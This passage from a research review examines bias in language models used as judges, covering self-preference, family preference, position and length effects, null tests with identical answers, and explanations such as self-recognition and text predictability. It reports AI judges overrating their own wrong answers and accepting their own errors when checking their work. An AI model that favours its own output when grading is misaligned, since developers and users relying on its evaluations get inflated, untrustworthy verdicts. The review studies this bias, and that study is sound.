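This could produce the pattern in the table without any favouritism. A strong model's wrong answers are likely to be more convincing than those of the weaker models that supply many of its substitutes, so the strong model would seem to prefer its own. A weak model's substitutes would often be better than its own attempt, which would make its excess negative. Pure guessing would leave Llama-3.2-3B near zero on MMLU instead of at −12.6.

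News summaries are an even clearer case. GPT-4's substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all much newer than GPT-4. A summary can lose narrowly to its opponent and still be good, so GPT-4's preference for the substitutes may just reflect their better writing.

Roytburg and colleagues checked whether judges and their substitutes were of similar ability. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its substitutes. This suggests that their overall ability was similar, but it doesn't show that their particular wrong answers were equally convincing. The average result also hardly changed with the number of substitutes per question, which rules out a problem caused by having too few substitutes, but not one caused by unequal quality.

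A more direct check uses only the two substitutes closest to the judge in accuracy. The next table shows averages over mathematics, MMLU and code, with standard errors in brackets. The last column includes only substitutes that made the same error as the judge, such as choosing the same wrong option.

| Judge | All substitutes | Two closest in accuracy | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (3.8) | +7.9 (2.5) |
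| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +3.9 (3.9) | +11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +2.1 (3.2) | +13.5 (2.3) |

With substitutes of similar ability, the excess shrinks for all three judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's remains about two standard errors above zero. Some of strong models' apparent self-favouritism therefore probably comes from comparing them with weaker models.

Roytburg and colleagues regard the three versions as consistent, but four of the eleven judges change sign between them. The figures also conflict with the main results. Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 with all substitutes, but its excess is positive on each of the three datasets in the main table. The check is useful only for the larger differences.

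A better control would also have unrelated judges, like those in *PRIMEAPE*, vote on the same pairs. If they prefer Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers to the substitutes too, the shared part of the excess reflects how convincing the answers are.

Substitutes can also be too similar to the judge's own answer. If Qwen2.5-72B favours the wrong answers of other Qwen models, using them as substitutes subtracts part of the preference the test is meant to measure. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded models from the judge's family, the average excess rose only from 1.97 to 2.27 points, so family preference had hidden little of the excess on average, though it might matter more for particular judges. Excluding relatives still leaves similarities between models from different developers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point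 out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or training on one another's outputs.

### Guessing, or believing the same mistake

A judge may not be guessing even when it votes for the substitute as often as for its own answer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer over a correct one by Llama-3.2-1B 99.6% of the time, and for the substitutes 87.4% of the time. A guessing judge would split its votes about evenly, so something about Llama's correct answers must have led Qwen to reject them, perhaps the poor writing of a very small model. The substitute test shows that authorship isn't the main cause of such votes, but it can't identify the cause.

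Roytburg and colleagues also offer the entropy of each vote as evidence of uncertainty. Entropy is 1 bit when a judge is split evenly and 0 when it is certain. On the failed questions, a judge's entropy when assessing its own answers had a correlation of 0.85 with its entropy when assessing substitutes. Similar entropy doesn't count against favouritism, though, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own answer 80% and a substitute 20% is strongly biased, yet its entropy is about 0.72 bits both times.

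A third explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake when judging as when answering. In the Australian example, a judge that answers "Sydney" will also vote for "Sydney" over "Canberra", whoever wrote it, but that error would not lead it to vote for "Melbourne". The test would record an excess even though authorship had no effect on the vote.

Restricting the substitutes to the same error removes this difference. With that restriction, eight of the eleven judges have an excess at or below zero. The three in the table above still have an excess well above zero, so agreement about the final answer can't fully explain their votes. These judges may be responding to their own reasoning or style.

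Shared beliefs probably matter more when the judge sees no competing answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six image-capable models answer medical questions and then check wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote each answer. After the researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how acceptable each model's errors are, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. If a model accepts 60% of comparable errors by others, odds 2.3 times higher would mean accepting about 78% of its own.

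These effects are large, and the adjustment addresses one weakness of the substitute test by accounting for the fact that some models' errors are more convincing than others'. But when Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing the proposed answer, the models repeated the original error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases. A model that reaches the same wrong conclusion twice will naturally accept that conclusion when asked to check it.

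### Which figure does a user need?

The substitute test measures how much of the unearned credit a judge gives itself is due to authorship. Researchers studying the causes of bias need this figure. Someone choosing a judge for a leaderboard may instead need the total unearned credit, because incompetence alone can lead a judge to favour its own answers.

Suppose a judge and a rival each fail 20 of 100 questions, with 10 failures in common. Suppose also that the judge catches every error on questions it can answer and accepts half of the errors on questions it can't.

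| | Judge's own errors | Rival's errors |
|---|---|---|
| On questions the judge failed | 20 | 10 |
| On questions the judge answered correctly | 0 | 10 |
| Errors accepted | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The judge accepts its own errors twice as often as its rival's. The substitute test would find no excess, because the judge treats both models alike on the questions they both failed. The judge still has an unfair advantage on the leaderboard, because all of its own errors are on questions it can't answer, where it can't detect them.

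Pombal and colleagues' measure includes this advantage. Over a whole benchmark, they divide the rate at which a judge passes its own failed answers by the rate at which it passes failed answers from unrelated models. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", the ratio averages about 1.14 across twelve judges and is significantly above 1 for only two of them. The average rates in Roytburg and colleagues' data, 38.8% and 34.0%, also give a ratio of 1.14.

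On programming tasks, Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 20 for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 17 to 25). GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio's denominator is very small because GPT-5 rarely passes other models' failures, and GPT-5's own failures are likely to be on problems it misunderstood. The ratio is therefore a good reason not to let GPT-5 mark its own code, but only weak evidence that it prefers code because it wrote it.

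When a model checks only its own work, it matters even less whether it favours itself or simply can't tell that an answer is wrong, because the developer has the same problem either way. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and still accepted at the end, and the models corrected at most 5.9%.

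### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict (chain-of-thought). That could mean less favouritism or just better judging. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with substitutes to separate the two explanations. Each cell below gives the excess in percentage points, first without reasoning and then with it.

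| Judge | Mathematics | MMLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | +0.3 → −12.2 | +1.0 → +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → +4.4 | +23.3 → +9.7 | +9.0 → +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 → +18.9 | +10.3 → −4.8 | +6.6 → +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → +18.4 | +12.9 → +10.3 | +6.9 → +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 → +8.3 | +17.1 → +10.3 | +0.5 → +2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit inconsistent and describe a rise in self-preference on MMLU. That rise is in the uncorrected rate, which went up for four of the five judges, while the excess over substitutes fell for all five. Across the three tasks, the excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, but in mathematics it rose for three judges, including by 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This may be because a judge reasoning through a mathematics problem repeats its original mistake and is then more likely to favour its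 own answer.

The two runs also used very different numbers of questions (for Llama-3.3-70B, 58 failed MMLU questions without reasoning and 591 with it), so some of these changes may come from the choice of questions. A fair test would give the same failed questions to the same judge with and without reasoning.

The re-test also does not cover the method that worked best for Chen and colleagues, which used models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues instead asked ordinary models to think step by step. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of more recent models on IFEval and found that more effort did not reduce self-preference.

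## How are the effects of order, length, style and prompt measured?

Order, length, tone and the judge's instructions are easier to study than authorship because the researcher can change one of them and hold the rest constant. These experiments usually keep the judges and the answers' authors fixed, so authorship can't explain a change in verdict.

### Showing each pair both ways

When a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and must pick a winner each time, it can pick the same answer twice, the first position twice, or the second position twice. The last two results are order reversals.

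A reversal does not prove position bias, because a judge that can't decide will also reverse sometimes. Awuni and colleagues work out how often. Suppose the judge ignores position and picks the answer it prefers with probability *p*, independently each time. It reverses when it picks that answer once and the other answer once, which can happen in two ways:

reversal rate from noise = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

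The rate reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5 and the judge is choosing at random. Mixing easy and hard pairs doesn't raise this limit, because no average of rates can exceed the highest of them.

Now suppose the judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability *q*. It reverses when it picks the same slot twice:

reversal rate from position = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This rate is never below 50%, and it reaches 100% for a judge that always picks the first slot.

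| Judge in the four-family study | Pairs reversed | *q*, if only position mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.8% | 0.88 |
| Yi | 53.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama | 47.3% | – |
| Qwen | 42.1% | – |
| All four | 55.4% | – |

Gemma's reversal rate is far above the maximum that noise alone could produce, and Yi's is slightly above it. For Llama and Qwen, Awuni and colleagues conclude that the reversal rate can't distinguish noise from mild position bias.

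Most judges respond to both position and content, and the two formulas are special cases of a more general one. Let *s* be the pull of the first slot and *c* the pull of the preferred answer, so that the judge picks the first slot with probability 0.5 + *s* + *c* when its preferred answer is there and 0.5 + *s* − *c* when it isn't. Then

reversal rate = 0.5 + 2*s*² − 2*c*²

A reversal rate above 50% therefore means position affects the verdict more than content does. A judge with *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3 reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs, although it picks the first slot 70% of the time.

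The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number, because noise alone would split them evenly between the two slots. In the four-family study, the answer shown first won 77.8% of the verdicts, about 55 points more than the answer shown second. Pairs with a consistent winner add nothing to this gap, because the winner appears once in each slot. The gap must therefore come from the 55.4% of pairs that reversed, and nearly all of those must have favored the first slot. Because so few reversals can have favored the second slot, this must be roughly true of every judge on the panel. Llama and Qwen are therefore position-biased too, and Yi must pick the first slot about three-quarters of the time, more often than one would infer from its *q* of 0.63.

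Which slot a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* placed a news article either before or after two summaries of it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice for 52% of pairs and the second slot twice for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A preference for the first answer is therefore specific to a model and prompt together, and may disappear when the prompt is rearranged.

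Allowing ties also changes the measured effect of order. When forced to choose, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice on 27.1% of pairs with the article first. With an "Equal" option, it reversed on only 12.8%, but it called a tie in just one of the two orders on another 26.4%. Order therefore affected 39.2% of pairs, up from 27.1%, although a study that counts only changes of winner would have reported an improvement.

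### What a tie conceals

The four-family study splits the point between two answers when the judge's choice changes with their order. This removes position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer scores every pair as a draw. But it also removes any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Gemma's choice changed on almost four pairs in five, so a preference for its own family's answers could show up in little more than one pair in five.

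The family preference of 6.7 points reported earlier is therefore diluted, and on the pairs with consistent verdicts it is 21.1 points. That figure is too high to use as a corrected estimate, and Awuni and colleagues present it only as a sensitivity check. If excluding the inconsistent pairs had removed the same share from every judge, we would expect a preference of about 15 points (6.7 ÷ 0.446). Much of the remaining 6 points probably comes from the changed mix of judges. Qwen, the most consistent judge, now counts for more than Gemma, and Qwen's family also wrote the best answers, so differences in answer quality no longer cancel out.

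Position bias can also look like family bias. Used alone, the Gemma judge disagreed with the full panel on 58.3% of comparisons. Most of that disagreement probably comes from Gemma's tendency to choose the answer shown first, though the figure alone might suggest that Gemma heavily favours models from its own family.

### A study of fifteen judges

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of order effects, covering 15 judges, about 40 evaluated models and more than 150,000 judgments. Its main design pairs each answer in a fixed pool with a baseline answer to the same question. The baseline answers come from an older model, Vicuna-13B, on MT-Bench, and from a human on DevBench, a software-development benchmark.

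Shi and colleagues use three measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated trials of an identical prompt that give the most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of response pairs for which the judge's verdict on the two responses stays the same when their order is swapped. Preference fairness measures which position the inconsistent verdicts favor, from −1 (all favor the first) to +1 (all favor the second).

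| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that position bias in capable judges isn't random variation. The first two columns support this, though their scales differ slightly. A stability of 0.97 over three trials means that about 9% of questions got a split vote, so any two runs would agree about 94% of the time, still well above GPT-4's 82% after a swap.

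Repeating the same prompt can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first slot gives the same verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge in the study (0.992) and was also among the most position-biased.

The direction of the bias often changed between the two benchmarks. The different tasks may explain this, but so may the option to declare a tie, which the judges had only on DevBench.

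Shi and colleagues also report that consistency rises strongly with the difference in quality between the answers. This is plausible, since a larger *c* lowers the reversal rate, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measure the difference in quality by how far an evaluatee's win rate is from 50%, using the same judge's verdicts and counting each reversal as half a win. A judge that reverses on every pair therefore gives a win rate of 50% and a measured difference of zero, however much the answers differ in quality. The measured difference can never exceed half the consistency, so part of the relationship follows from how the difference is calculated. A proper test would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts.

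### Two copies of the same answer

A null test gives the judge two identical answers, so there is no difference in quality. A fair judge should call a tie, and any other verdict is a false preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls these false preferences "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

A judge that always outputs "tie" would pass a null test but be useless, so Usami and colleagues paired each null test with a real comparison. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers labelled as better or worse. For each question, the judge was given two copies of the better answer as the null test, and the better answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders, as the real comparison. They ran both under a neutral instruction and under a strict one meant to discourage weakly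 supported preferences.

The researchers divided the calls into 12 blocks, kept the null test and the real comparison for each question in different blocks, and balanced the sequence of orders and instructions. If they had run all the null tests first, a change in the model service halfway through could have looked like a difference between the tests. To pass, a judge needed a false-preference rate below 5% and had to choose the better answer at least 75% of the time, allowing for sampling error in both.

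| Judge | Instruction | False preferences | Better answer chosen | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

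The gpt-oss rows come from a later run on the same questions, without the blocked schedule. Under the strict instruction, both Qwen judges passed the null test but failed the real comparison, although Qwen3.6 missed by only half a point. Qwen2.5 failed mostly because of ties, which rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Whether the strict instruction made it a worse judge depends on how bad a wrong choice is compared with a tie.

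A judge that shows no false preferences in 102 tests could still have a true rate as high as 2.9%. Under the neutral instruction, gpt-oss showed two, an observed rate of only 2%, but its true rate could be as high as 6.0%, so it did not meet the standard. A larger study of 485 questions found no false preferences for another Qwen judge, which lowers the upper limit to 0.6%. That judge also passed the real comparison overall, but under the strict instruction it chose the better answer in only 37.7% of comparisons from the category on following precise instructions.

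The false-preference rate also depends on the type of input. In a smaller study, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts, but picked a winner in all 80 tests where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results gives a rate of 67%, which is not a useful measure of how Llama judges ordinary answers.

Identical copies are an easy test, however, because the judge only has to detect that the texts match. The same Llama model also judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements. It picked a winner every time, and for 58 of the pairs it chose the same slot in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B also passed the test with copies, but it chose the same slot in both orders for 32 of the 60 pairs and the same answer for 27. Those 27 choices could reflect real differences in quality that the list of requirements missed, but differences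 in quality can't explain choosing the same slot in both orders, because swapping the answers doesn't change their quality.

Code allows a stricter version of this test. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct solutions written differently, and checked that both solutions gave the same output for every permitted input. Three judges called a tie in both orders on all 96 tasks, under both instructions. They also nearly always preferred a correct solution to a faulty one. The tasks came from only eight simple templates, so judges may do worse on real programs.

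### Changing length, tone and citations

For features of the answer itself, researchers usually compare verdicts before and after an edit, as in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Their framework, CALM, uses two measures:

- the robustness rate: the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit;
- the consistency rate: the share that stay the same when the judge sees the original prompt again.

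The consistency rate shows how much of the change is noise. This table gives results for four of their six judges on pairs taken from preference data:

| Judge | Same prompt again | Order swapped | Fake citation added | Told that most people prefer one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 56.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
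| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed 18.2% of its verdicts when the order changed, but it also changed 14.4% when given an identical prompt again. The robustness rate therefore makes its position bias look much larger than it is, and the fake citations had almost no effect beyond this noise. GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as consistent as the other judges on identical prompts but far more sensitive to order and citations.

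The robustness rate doesn't show which way verdicts change. If lengthening an answer gains it 10% of the verdicts and loses it another 10%, the rate is 80% but the average bias is zero. Ye and colleagues found effects in both directions, with some judges choosing padded answers more often and others less often. A study should therefore also report the average change in the verdict, as defined in the first section. Direction also matters in tests that add fake citations, because a judge that notices an invented source is right to mark the answer down, but doing so lowers its robustness rate.

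### Does the edit change the quality?

The main objection to these tests is that an edit may change the answer's quality. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the better answer in an angry tone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then kept its original verdict only 25.6% of the time. In one case, the question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Claude still rated the angry answer as more direct and precise, but switched to the other one because the confrontational tone might put users off. Many people would agree with that verdict, so it isn't clearly biased unless the judge's instructions rule out considering tone.

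The objection doesn't apply when the researcher changes only the instructions, because telling the judge that most people prefer one answer doesn't change the quality of that answer. This cue had a large effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labelling an author as a member of a minority group had no effect beyond noise (91.4% of verdicts stayed the same, compared with 91.5% when the same prompt was repeated). But a judge that follows the majority isn't obviously wrong, since other people's opinions are normally some evidence of quality.

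The safest way to test for length bias is to lengthen an answer without adding new content. Zheng and colleagues did this with reworded lists, but repetition makes an answer slightly worse, so their test can miss a mild preference for length. Ye and colleagues instead lengthened only the worse answer in each pair, so that small improvements shouldn't change the winner. The judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts, compared with 97% to nearly 100% when the same prompt was repeated. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both original answers and the longer version, so the edit didn't introduce a new author.

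A researcher can also make all the answers about the same length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary at first won 74% of decided pairs. After each model revised its summary until the word count was within 10% of a target, the longer summary won 57%. The average difference in length between winners and losers fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

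Some of the drop from 74% to 57% may not be bias, because a longer summary can contain more facts. The remaining 57% is hard to attribute to length, since one extra word should hardly matter. Perhaps the models that write better summaries also tend to write close to the maximum permitted length.

Revising a summary up to 100 times could also damage it. The paper reports almost no correlation between the number of revisions and the judges' verdicts, which makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't show that the content stayed the same. Having people compare the versions before and after editing, without knowing which is which, would test this more directly. If they find the two equally good on average, a judge's preference is much easier to call a bias. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 pairs of supposedly equal answers from their results because nobody had confirmed that they were equal.

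Another useful control is to have GPT-4 Turbo rewrite an answer without changing its length or tone. If the judge's verdict still shifts, some of the effect comes from the rewriting.

### The judge's own set-up

The rating scale, the prompt and the judge model can also be tested by changing one and keeping the answers fixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested every combination of all three. Ten reasoning models rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity, using three levels of prompt detail and four scales, giving 120 set-ups for each task. The researchers converted all scores to a 1–7 scale and defined bias as the average difference from human ratings.

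Changing only the scale moved this bias by up to 0.93 points. Most of the large shifts came from one scale, −3 to 3, on the toxicity task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. If a judge gives a harmless sentence 0 to mean "not toxic", that score converts to 4 out of 7. Changing the scale moved toxicity bias by 0.19 points on average, but by 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. More detailed prompts also reduced the problem, which a study with only one prompt could not have shown.

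In a second task, the same models decided whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct, with the right answer in the prompt. The set-ups differed in prompt detail, judge model and reasoning effort. Here "leniency" means the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this report.

| What changed | Effect on this leniency |
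|---|---|
| Most detailed prompt instead of the basic one | Fell from 81.3% to 52.4% |
| Judge model | Differed by up to 56.1 points |
| Low instead of medium reasoning effort | Almost none |

These large percentage-point differences amount to few verdicts because the judges made few errors. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 answers, so a shift of 28.9 points is about six verdicts. That could still matter on a leaderboard with small gaps, or in a safety test where accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one.

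The accuracy figure is probably too high because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, which happened in 553 of the 600 cases. Any mistake that nearly all the set-ups made would therefore count as correct.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth out of ten in two others. A comparison of judges that uses only one combination may not hold for others.

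### When two factors change together

These designs fail to isolate the effect of one factor when a second factor changes with it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare answers to 29 tasks 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task went against the majority. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answer A won the majority on 72% of the tasks, which Yagubyan reports as a significant preference for the first position.

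But answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o. If A always appeared first, the 72% could reflect position bias, self-preference or better answers from GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan acknowledges the possible self-preference. The order is also unclear, because Yagubyan describes it as random in each trial but treats A as the answer shown first. If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer and the order was random, the 72% isn't evidence of position bias, and some of the 13.6% may be position bias that looks like noise.

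The other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chose A on 59% of the tasks, which isn't significantly different from half. The result may therefore depend on using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the difference between the judges is only four tasks.

Recording the order and the author separately would have solved most of the problem. Here is an invented example:

| | GPT-4o-mini's answer first | GPT-4o's answer first |
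|---|---|---|
| Wins for GPT-4o-mini's answer | 80% | 50% |

The average is 65%, so GPT-4o-mini's answers do 15 points better than even, regardless of position. Being first adds another 15 points, and being second subtracts 15. A researcher with only the first column would see a 30-point advantage and couldn't divide it between authorship and position. Even with both columns, the 15 points for authorship combine quality with self-preference, and separating those requires other judges or a reference score.

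The correctness task in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study has a similar gap. In every set-up, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Because all the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers raise the possibility of something close to self-preference. But with only one model being evaluated, the study can't distinguish a preference for Gemini's answers from a tendency to accept wrong answers from any model.

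Factors can also interact, so testing them one at a time can be misleading. Under Usami and colleagues' neutral instruction, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 87.3% of the time in one order and 77.5% in the other. Under the strict instruction, the effect of order reversed, and the figures were 46.1% and 71.6%.

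## Why do judges favour their own or related models?

In most studies so far, nobody tells the judge who wrote an answer, so if it still overrates its own answers, something in the text must be responsible. The judge might recognise its own writing, or just find it familiar. It might also have learned the same habits, or make the same mistakes, as the model that wrote the answer. These explanations are hard to separate because a judge's own text has all these properties at once.

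### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model was then shown its own summary next to one by a person or another model and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After further training on about 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

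This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A model that writes unusually detailed summaries will be easy to recognise, and a judge that favours detail will prefer its summaries even without recognising them.

The training experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed recognition deliberately. But the recognition and quality questions both show two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained to choose its own summary for the first question may keep choosing it for the second. That would produce the linear relationship between recognition and self-preference even if untrained models never use recognition when they judge.

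As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the model to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers take this as evidence that the training procedure did not create the relationship, but we would also expect this result if any habit learned on one question carries over to the other. They describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

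Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On programming tasks, the judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. But the judges' answers determined which outputs went into each group, and a judge may be more likely both to claim code and to pass it if the code looks right. It would help to know how the judges treated failed code by other models that they wrongly claimed as their own.

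The same two studies found that recognition and self-preference are both stronger when the judge sees two texts side by side. This fits the recognition theory. It may also happen because a pairwise judge has to choose, so a slight preference that would be rounded away on a rating scale decides the verdict.

To isolate the effect of recognition, a researcher could paraphrase the judge's answers until it can no longer identify them, and have people check that the quality hasn't changed. A second set of paraphrases that the judge still recognises would show how much of any change comes from paraphrasing alone. If recognition matters, self-preference should fall only in the first set.

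In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. This suggests that a judge doesn't have to recognise an answer as exactly its own to favour it, although the judges could have mistaken related models' writing for their own.

### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how predictable a whole text is to that model:

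perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text's perplexity is 2 if its tokens have a typical probability of one half, and 4 if the typical probability is one quarter. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because it is predictable to them. They tested this using 33,000 conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could calculate favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have no additional effect.

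The study could not test this explanation on GPT-4, its most biased judge, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the model's perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred its rival's. Another judge, an OpenAssistant model, doesn't fit the explanation, because it favoured predictable text more than people did yet underrated its own answers.

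In the four-family study, Awuni and colleagues extended this idea to related models by measuring how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Coming from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by 35%, but by only 12% once the regression included predictability. The log-odds coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

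Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, partly because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A simplified linear version of the regression shows how little can be inferred from the percentage.

Suppose models in a family share a style, and the judge rewards the style itself. Predictability has no effect on the verdict, but it is a noisy sign of the style. Adding it to the regression then reduces the family coefficient by

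reduction = variance in predictability due to style / total variance in predictability

where both variances are among answers with the same relation to the judge. If style accounts for 61% of that variance, the coefficient falls by 61%, although familiarity causes none of the preference.

If familiarity instead causes all of the preference, the coefficient could again fall by only 61%, because the first 400 characters are an imperfect guide to how familiar the whole answer is. This would happen if 61% of the variance in the measurement reflected the true familiarity. The same result is therefore compatible with familiarity causing none of the preference or all of it.

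An experiment could settle whether predictability causes the preference by changing predictability while keeping quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues recommend. For instance, a researcher could write many paraphrases of an answer and keep pairs in which the first version is more predictable to Qwen and the second to Yi. If each judge prefers the version that is more predictable to it, a difference in quality can't be the reason, because both judges should prefer the better version.

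The paraphrases would still differ in style, so a second experiment should keep the same answers and change the judge. The researcher could train a copy of the Qwen judge on unrelated text in Yi's style, without showing it any ratings, which would make Yi's answers more predictable to that copy. If the copy also began to favour those answers, and another copy trained on the same amount of neutral text did not, familiarity would be a much more convincing explanation.

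Other evidence suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter, they still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on medical conversations. The groups are broad, so a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable ones within them.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a related bias that arises when a judge compares answers in two languages. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge leaned towards English answers.

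### Telling the judge who wrote it

Authorship is easier to manipulate when the researcher supplies it as a label. Chae and colleagues did this with their story-element task, in which ten recent models chose from a common list of prewritten sentences, so prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the other 299 still identified the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

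The corrected estimate of blind self-preference was close to zero without the two flat judges. Individual judges may still have differed, since the standard deviation across all ten was 0.41 points on the seven-point scale.

Chae and colleagues regard the blind result as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But all the judges read sentences from the same list in shuffled order, so the text was probably not much more predictable to the model that had chosen it. The result is evidence against judges having a general preference for their own choices, but they could still prefer prose they wrote themselves.

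For the label test, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge, 400 in total. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other was by another model, and the judge had given them nearly equal blind scores. The judge then scored each selection separately under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", three times each. These are the average scores:

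| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

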